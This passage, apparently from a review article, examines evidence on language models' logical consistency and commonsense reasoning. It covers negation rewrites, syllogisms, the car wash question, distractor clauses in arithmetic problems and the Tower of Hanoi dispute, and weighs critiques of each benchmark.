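The scoring may explain much of that decline. If p is the probability of "dog" and q the probability of "mammal", the score for "if dog, then mammal" is 1 − p(1 − q), and a model passes if it scores above 0.75. A weak model that gives both words a low probability, with p = q = 0.2, scores 0.84 and passes. A stronger model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 scores 0.64 and fails, even though it gives both correct words a higher probability. People also normally call a golden retriever a dog, not a mammal, so a model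 that imitates their writing should favor "dog". Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that larger models reason worse. These results are weak evidence about whether a finished assistant would contradict itself in conversation.

### Five versions of the same question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested finished assistants on CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 question families. Each family has a plain base question and four logical rewrites, and the model must reply "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". For example, one base question is whether cats are mammals, and its double negation is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?"

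This benchmark has known answers, so it measures robust correctness, the share of families in which the model gets all five versions right. In the table, each rewrite's column shows how often a model got both the base question and that rewrite right. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base accuracy | Robust correctness | Contraposition | Double negation | Reversed question | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
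| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
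| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered all five questions correctly in only 60.3% of families. Five questions give a model more chances to make a mistake than one, but if the rewrites were no harder than the base questions, and the model's errors were independent, it would still have got about 0.989⁵, or 95%, of families entirely right. So the rewrites were harder for it than the base questions.

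Contraposition and double negation caused most of that model's failures. Putting the question in the passive voice, which doesn't change its logic, made almost no difference. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary rewording no longer affects strong models much. Negation is harder because the model has to track how many times the meaning has flipped. Without reasoning, even the larger GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly in only half of the nested-negation families.

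Reasoning helps with this. o4-mini, an older and smaller reasoning model, got 96.9% of families entirely right, and high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4%. Telling it to think step by step raised the score to only 61.7%. Gu and Chen claim that stacked negations are considerably harder for language models than for people, but they report no human scores on these questions. Many readers would probably get some of them wrong too.

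### Did reasoning make GPT-5.4 worse at "all" and "some"?

High effort did not change GPT-5.4's robust correctness, which stayed at 86.6% (303 of 350 families), because large gains and losses offset each other. The share of nested-negation families it got right rose from 50% to 94%, and it also improved on conditional fallacies and propositional logic, for a total gain of 36 families. But on quantifier questions, which depend on words such as "all" and "some", its share fell from 92% to 20%, a loss of 36 families.

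The quantifier category has 250 individual questions. GPT-5.4 got 131 right and answered "cannot be determined" to the other 119, which Gu and Chen scored as wrong. So the entire drop came from those 119 answers, and the model never said "yes" where the answer key had "no", or the reverse.

Whether that was a mistake depends on what the questions assumed. Logicians disagree about whether "all" implies "some", and *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "All unicorns are mammals". In traditional logic, the sentence implies that unicorns exist, and therefore that some unicorns are mammals. In modern logic, it means only that anything that is a unicorn is a mammal, which can be true even if there are no unicorns. So when the premise is that all members of a group have a property and the question is whether some of them do, the right answer in modern logic is "cannot be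 determined". A model that reasons at length may be more likely to take this into account.

Gu and Chen checked the base questions by hand for ambiguous answers, but their paper gives no example from the quantifier category, so it does not settle the matter. They say the model rejected "valid universal/existential inferences", which would fit questions about inferring "some" from "all".

The pattern of refusals suggests this can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 declined to commit on 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the reversed questions and 26 of the quantifier rewrites, but only 5 of the contrapositions. If a base question was undecidable because it didn't say whether anything of that kind existed, a faithful rewrite should be undecidable too, so the counts should be similar across all five versions. Either some rewrites changed the question's meaning, or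 the wording itself affected the model's caution. Reasoning doesn't always produce this caution, since o4-mini got 90% of the quantifier rewrites right.

Until someone checks the individual questions, the fall to 20% is poor evidence that reasoning damages a model's logic. Without the quantifier category, high reasoning effort raises GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

Still, other evidence suggests that written reasoning can make models too strict. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on conclusions that hold unless something unusual intervenes. For example, one may provisionally conclude from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Among models that scored above 75% when answering directly, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by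 an average of 11 points, with large differences between models. They found that most models either treated rules like "Birds fly" as having no exceptions or failed to distinguish provisional conclusions from strict proofs. These questions allow exceptions by design, so the similarity to CRTBench is only suggestive.

### Syllogisms, where the best models do well

GPT-5.4 had less trouble with syllogisms, which also involve "all" and "some". A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers". In CRTBench's syllogism category, GPT-5.4 got 94% of families right both with and without reasoning.

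In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 14 models a larger set of these arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. They adapted 40 arguments from published psychology experiments and made three more versions of each, one with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons" in place of the meaningful ones, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Six models scored above 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% and gave the same verdict on all four versions 99% of the time. The models may have seen the published experiments in training, but the versions with invented words make simple recall a less likely explanation for these results.

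Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh also looked for belief bias, a tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B judged 85.3% of arguments correctly when logic and plausibility agreed, but only 53.6% when they conflicted. The gap was less than two percentage points for the four most accurate models. People are prone to this bias too, so the best models may well be more logical than most of their users on this narrow task.

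The weaker models again show that a model can be consistent but wrong. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same verdict on all four versions of 75% of the arguments, compared with 66.2% for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. But it did so mostly by rejecting arguments whether or not they were valid. It recognised only 16.2% of the valid arguments, and its accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 69.8% for the larger model.

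### Who stands in front of whom?

The ordering puzzles by Jiang and Zhai can have thousands of premises, while a syllogism has two. Each puzzle lists every pair of neighbours in a line, in shuffled order. The rewritten version rewords some statements, such as changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffles the list. Neither change should affect the answer.

GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both scored at least 94% on the original prompts for lists of up to 128 people. With 1,024 people, they scored 77.5% and 76%, where guessing would score 50%. At that length, each gave matching answers to the two versions only about 67% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.16 for GPT-5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

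Wording mattered too. When the researchers replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original prompts fell from 93.1% to 70.9% across all lengths. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half of the questions. The two puzzles have the same logic, so the model evidently handled the relation less well when it was expressed as "left" and "right".

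GPT-5.4 did much better once it could reason. The table shows its percentage accuracy at each level of effort:

| Effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Rewritten, 4 to 1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Rewritten, 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

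At medium and high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no errors with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people and high effort, it scored 94% on the original prompts but only 65% on the rewritten ones. None of its answers hit the length limit, so the limit did not cut its reasoning short.

When Jiang and Zhai doubled the list to 2,048 people, they also changed how they rewrote the statements, so the added length may not be what caused the model to fail. The rewritten statements all described one end of the line in the shorter lists but were scattered at random in the 2,048-person lists. Scattering them in the shorter lists lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 without reasoning from 82.6% to 74.9% on the rewritten prompts. Jiang and Zhai report no such comparison for high effort, and they do not attribute the failure to length alone. A fair test would scatter the rewritten statements at every length and use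 high effort throughout. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these consistency tests, but OpenAI has since released a newer one.

The high scores also need a caveat, because the puzzle has a shortcut. Every question is about the two people at the ends of the line, who each appear in only one statement, while everyone else appears in two. If the only statement about Heather is that she is in front of Charles, she must be first in line and therefore in front of everybody. So a near-perfect score with 1,024 people doesn't show that GPT-5.4 linked 1,023 statements into a chain. But the shortcut also makes GPT-5.4's failures with 2,048 people harder to excuse, because the model only had to find one statement and read it correctly.

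## Why do models miss conditions that a question leaves unstated?

The ordering puzzles include every fact the solver needs, but everyday questions leave most of them out. One such question spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question doesn't state this requirement, and the short distance suggests walking.

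The question began as a post on the social network Mastodon. All four chat assistants in that post recommended walking (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *The Model Says Walk*, 2026). The question then drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026).

### Fifty-three models and one car wash

Within days, a company called Opper, which sells access to many models through one service, tried the question on 53 of them. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes the method. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 42 models chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times:

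| Correct answers out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | Seven models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

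A model can get all ten runs right by luck, since one that answers correctly three times in four has about a 6% chance of doing so.

A correct answer also doesn't show that a model took the requirement into account. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. On the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

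Wunderlich argues that the models have learned to associate short distances with walking, and that this association competes with the reasoning about the car. This explanation fits the wrong answers, which were mostly about fuel and convenience. But it relies on what the models wrote, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

### Did newer models do better?

For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) tried a version with a distance of 100 feet in May, using consumer chat apps. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 failed with thinking mode off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Grok 4.3 passed in two modes but failed in its default mode, which sets the reasoning time automatically. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes.

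With thinking turned off, the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Horrocks infers that they shared one response path. If so, the four answers amount to a single failure.

Horrocks ran each setting only once, so the finer comparisons are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 failed in April and passed in May. Horrocks attributes this to an update, but it could also be chance if the model answers inconsistently. Horrocks's wording was also less clear than the original, since it said only that the car was dirty, not that the user wanted to wash it.

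The text around the question also affects whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with a short structured prompt, but in at most 30% of runs when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a real product.

Another problem for any later test of this exact question is that newer models may have trained on the online discussion of it. Horrocks raises this possibility for Claude. None of the tests here covers the models of autumn 2026.

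### How distance and purpose combine

Li and colleagues measured the pull toward walking directly, in seven open-weight models. They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" as the start of its answer, and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of 0 means the two words are equally likely. At +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and a negative score means "drive" is more likely.

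They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one. Distance should not affect the answer to the car wash question, because walking always leaves the car at home. A model that treated the need to bring the car as decisive would score below zero at every distance, and its curve would be flat.

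No model's curve was flat. The scores for the car wash fell as the distance grew, much as the scores for coffee did, but from a lower starting point. Li and colleagues summarise the pattern as

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative shift. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | First tested distance that favours driving to the car wash |
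|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B, a shift of −2.9 divides the odds of walking by about 18, a large effect which shows that the model responds to the purpose of the trip. But at 10 metres, its odds are more than 4,000 to 1 in favour of walking for coffee, and still about 130 to 1 in favour for the car wash.

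GPT-OSS-120B favours "drive" at every distance, but its score falls as the distance grows. It gets the question right mainly because it has little preference for walking, even when the coffee is 10 metres away.

"Roughly constant" describes some models poorly. At 10 metres, Qwen3-8B's shift is −8.8, nearly twice its average. Li and colleagues also report correlations of at least 0.80 between the paired curves, but any two steadily falling curves will correlate strongly, so this doesn't show that the gap between them stays the same. Even so, distance keeps affecting the answer when it should have no effect.

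The method scores the answer a model gives before writing any reasoning, so it captures an initial leaning that reasoning might reverse. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" in all six phrasings of the car wash question, but it chose "drive" only once in ten runs of Opper's test, which asked for reasoning. The two tests also differed in wording and distance, so the reasoning may not explain the change. Still, the score for an immediate answer is evidently a poor guide to the answers this model gives in practice.

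Misleading details have a similar effect on free-form answers. Li and colleagues asked 14 models, including closed ones, 500 everyday questions. Some questions had several versions, in which the misleading detail varied in strength. On these, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the detail was strong to 84.3% when it was weak.

### When the condition no longer applies

A model might also answer "drive" because it tends to recommend driving. A tester can detect this by removing the condition and checking whether the answer changes. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk.

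Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 question pairs, on this principle. The two versions in a pair usually differ by a word or two. For example, a question that depends on whether someone can carry an item might say "couch" in one version and "lamp" in the other. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five people judging each version agreed on the right action.

Let p(A) be how often a model chooses the action that a condition requires when the condition applies, and p(R) how often it chooses the same action when the condition has been removed. The model's selectivity is p(A) − p(R). If the condition requires driving, a model that always says "drive" chooses the required action every time the condition applies, but its selectivity is 0 because p(A) and p(R) are both 1.

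| | p(A) | p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models in the test acted on conditions that didn't apply more often than they missed ones that did. Claude Opus 4.6 respected essentially every condition that applied, but in 18% of its answers it also acted on conditions that didn't. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings determined which questions stayed in the set.

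Models mostly miss one kind of unstated condition, where some object has to be at the destination. On those questions the average p(A) was 0.73, against at least 0.92 for every other kind, and GPT-5.4 chose the right action only 47% of the time. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose "drive" in 46% of answers on average.

These models produced text under their default reasoning settings, so the result is more relevant to ordinary use than the distance scores are. But they had to state their choice on the first line, so only a model that reasons before it replies could work through the question before choosing.

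Paired questions can also mislead an automatic judge. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which condition each pair was testing and had it grade the answers. On the versions where that condition no longer applied, it graded 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

### Impossible requests full of numbers

In the tests of grade-school problems, o4-mini and two other models rarely flagged an impossible premise. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same failure in larger models and attributes it to "salience bias", in which prominent details such as numbers lead a model to calculate before checking whether the task is possible.

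The SaliTrap benchmark has 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The requests include quantities and procedures that make them resemble ordinary planning problems. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and not give a plan that ignores it.

| Model | Objected to the request (%) | Noticed the problem but complied (%) |
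|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 |

Wu and colleagues had a strong model attempt each request during construction, rewrote the requests it handled correctly, and kept the ones that caused failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Every request is also impossible, so a model that looked for a flaw in everything would do well. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in selectivity on CORE-100 but near the bottom here, which suggests that choosing between two offered actions and rejecting a request are different skills.

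Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They retested four models on cases where the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. Each model responded correctly in over 90% of those cases when the researchers revealed the problem or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task.

This is good evidence for the retested cases, but those were the most likely to support the claim because the model had already mentioned the problem once. They made up only 16% of DeepSeek-R1's responses. About 60% of its responses were outright failures, and the retest doesn't show whether the model knew the relevant fact in those.

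### Famous puzzles made trivial

A model can also overlook something the question does state, if the question resembles a famous one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles to remove the difficulty.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. For that to happen, the other two colour counts must both be zero, so the difference between them must be zero. Each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by either 0 or 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and adding or subtracting threes never turns any of these into zero, so the chameleons can't all become the same colour.

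The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The answer is now obviously yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon.

Models did much worse on the edited puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives smaller gaps.) Human annotators found leftovers from the original puzzle or its solution in 38 of o1's 97 answers. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 answered "yes" but showed only that the old proof of impossibility no longer worked, without describing the simple pairing.

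A fall in accuracy could mean that the model recited a familiar solution, or that it couldn't solve the edited problem at all. To separate these, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the edited puzzles into new settings. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams, with the logic unchanged. A model that can't do the reasoning should fail in both settings, while a model that recites should recover once the problem no longer looks familiar. The table gives the percentage of the 64 that each model got right:

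| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Every model recovered somewhat, so reciting explains part of the failure. GPT-4o gained 19 points. o3 gained only 5, which is about three puzzles and could easily be chance. o3 also shows no drop from the original puzzles on this subset.

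Reciting can't fully explain the misses, though, because o1 still missed 41% of supposedly obvious problems in their new settings. Some of those misses may be marking errors. o3 missed 12 of the 97 original puzzles in the full test but about 17 of the 64 in this one, so the two results must come from different answers or different marking.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness when models solve elementary-school problems. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, subtly changes the conditions of problems that a model may have seen in training. Changing a single phrase lowered the performance of leading models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by as much as 60%. Both models predate mid-2025, and o3's better results in the chameleon study suggest that this weakness was already shrinking.

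Malek and colleagues also tested tedious tasks that were not famous and left no information out. In one, the model had to pick which of four sets of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true. When the formulas could draw on 16 different statements, o1's accuracy fell from 100% to 35% as they became more deeply nested, where guessing would score 25%. In another, the model had to plan a trip within a budget. With 20 cities on the map and eight to visit, o1 found a valid plan in 75% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 5%, counting a case as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. These failures grew with the amount of work, and neither an overlooked condition nor a memorised solution explains them.

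### Are these just trick questions?

Many people blamed the car wash question rather than the models, including one quoted in an IBM article who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The complaint has some merit, because asking whether to walk or drive normally implies that both would work. Of the 10,000 people who answered the same forced choice for Opper, 28.5% also said "walk". Similarly, an edited version of a famous puzzle can look like a typing mistake, and a considerate reader might answer the question the writer probably intended.

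But a considerate reader would mention the discrepancy, and some models repeated the old solution without acknowledging the change. Misunderstanding also doesn't explain every failure on the car wash question. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into an automatic wash anyway, and then chose "walk".

The objection applies most strongly to SaliTrap, which uses requests rewritten to make the impossibility harder to spot, and least to CORE-100, which includes only questions that people largely agreed on. Models still missed more than a quarter of the CORE-100 conditions that required an object to be at the destination, and a real customer could plausibly ask a question about fitting tyres to a car.

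## When is an apparent failure the fault of the test?

It's easy to complain that a test is unfair when models fail it. Critics have made this complaint in detail about two of the best-known tests of this kind, both from researchers at Apple. They found real faults in both tests, but those faults don't account for all of the failures.

### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in grade-school math problems. They also made a test called GSM-NoOp, for "no operation", by adding distractors, which are clauses that were supposed to have no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the small Llama 3 8B both subtracted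 the five smaller ones and answered 185.

Every model in the study lost accuracy. These are some of the percentage scores:

| Model | Without the added clause | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into arithmetic without understanding them. But writers of school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a solver might reasonably assume that an odd detail is there for a reason.

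This excuse is better for some clauses than others. In the kiwi problem, small kiwis should still be counted. In another problem, Liam buys supplies at today's prices, which were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Both mistakes are hard to defend. In a third problem, the task is to find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the word "if" ties it to the question, so a careful person might well subtract the donated items.

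In March 2026, a replication tested whether ambiguity could explain the drop. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new distractor for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then labelled each distractor irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It labelled only 117, about one in eight, irrelevant.

One rejected distractor, in a problem about a basketball player's points, was that officials had reviewed three of his baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could plausibly change the total. One that passed was a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer.

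The replicators tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With all 945 distractors, accuracy fell by about as much as it had in 2024. With the 117 clean ones, it fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. Progress between 2024 and 2026 can't explain this, because the replicators used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The larger drop evidently came from the content of the added clauses, since adding a clean one did little harm.

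### Did the filter remove the hard cases?

The replication's filter may have thrown out the valid cases that cause the most failures, because models both wrote and audited the distractors. A clause that leads a model into a wrong calculation may also lead a model to label the clause ambiguous. The replication's standard was also generous to the models. Its example of a detail that a solver might reasonably act on is that 4 of the 20 apricots on a tree are unusually small, which is nearly the same as the kiwi problem.

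Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the distractors and kept 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two auditors' chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.32. If that figure describes the decision to keep or reject, the highest possible kappa at these rates is about 0.4, so the auditors mostly disagreed about how strict to be. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus kept.

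The clean set has only 117 questions, so the score of a model that gets about 95% of them right has a margin of error of roughly four points in either direction. That is precise enough to detect a drop of 30 points, but a real drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, also rebuilt the test, but selected their distractors differently. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each problem template, and a person chose one that did not affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract. They also wrote neutral clauses as controls. Some of these contained the same numbers as the distractor, in a context that suggested no calculation, and others contained no numbers at all. The table gives percentage accuracy when the models worked step by step:

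| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Neutral, without numbers | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Neutral, with the distractor's numbers | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Distractor | 78.0 | 55.6 |

Extra text alone barely lowered these models' scores. Extra numbers lowered them by 5 to 8 points, even in a clause that gave no reason to use the numbers, and a clause that suggested using them lowered scores by a further 12 to 23 points. Ambiguity does not easily explain the smaller drop. The larger one might be partly due to ambiguity, because the selection favoured clauses that were hard to ignore, and Qu and Gomes report no human answers to the finished problems.

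Older evidence also suggests that small models fail for reasons other than misreading the asker's intention. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B and a Phi-3 model eight worked examples whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause, then asked a new question of the same type. The examples should have made it clear that such clauses were to be ignored, but neither model improved.

The original drop of about 32 points therefore probably overstates GPT-4o's weakness, by an unknown amount. Small and older open models do seem to be misled by tempting details. For newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, there is little sign that a plainly irrelevant clause lowers accuracy much. This fits o4-mini's near-perfect scores when Golsefid surrounded the same kind of problem with irrelevant text. A better test would first have people solve every problem, then keep only those on which nearly all of them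 agree.

### Puzzles that grow

The second dispute is about puzzles with many steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. Most of the argument has been about two of these puzzles.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

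In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves in order. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers collected 25 answers per puzzle size from models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

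On the smallest puzzles, conventional models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the size at which these models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

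### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that was, by its own account, written mostly by Claude Opus. Its first objection is that the models may not have had enough tokens to answer. At about ten tokens per move, the final list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were limited to 64,000, so neither could have listed the moves for 13 disks.

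Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the token limit doesn't explain the collapse, because listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one answer from another person's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain unfinished answers but not illegal moves, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

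Random word choice doesn't seem to cause the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks at temperature zero, but solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with the usual random sampling.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models wrote correct programs with "very high accuracy", though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. This shows that the models could state the method, but the Tower of Hanoi is a famous programming exercise, and stating a procedure is different from carrying out hundreds of its steps. Someone who needs the moves should have the model write the program, but the puzzle is still a fair test of whether a model can follow a long procedure without running code.

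*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the test to examine the output limit more directly. It asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. No single reply needed to be long, yet the success rate still fell with more disks, and the model was failing at around eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often making legal moves back and forth without ever finishing.

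Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact point of failure is uncertain. But the Tower of Hanoi result held up against the objection that models lacked room to answer, at least for reasoning models of 2025.

### River crossings with no solution

In the River Crossing puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. They counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure, so a model would have scored zero even if it correctly said the puzzle was impossible.

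The revised paper drops these cases. It argues that the main finding stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first illegal move in that puzzle as early as move 4.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but a four-person boat makes the puzzle easy even at that size. One pair can ferry the other 99 across, one pair per trip, and return together each time, so nobody is separated from their agent. The solution repeats this pattern for 197 crossings. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

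Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for two and three pairs, so the early failures may have been a weakness of the particular models they tested. In any case, the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. The standard method for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, while a short river crossing can require a lot of trial and error.

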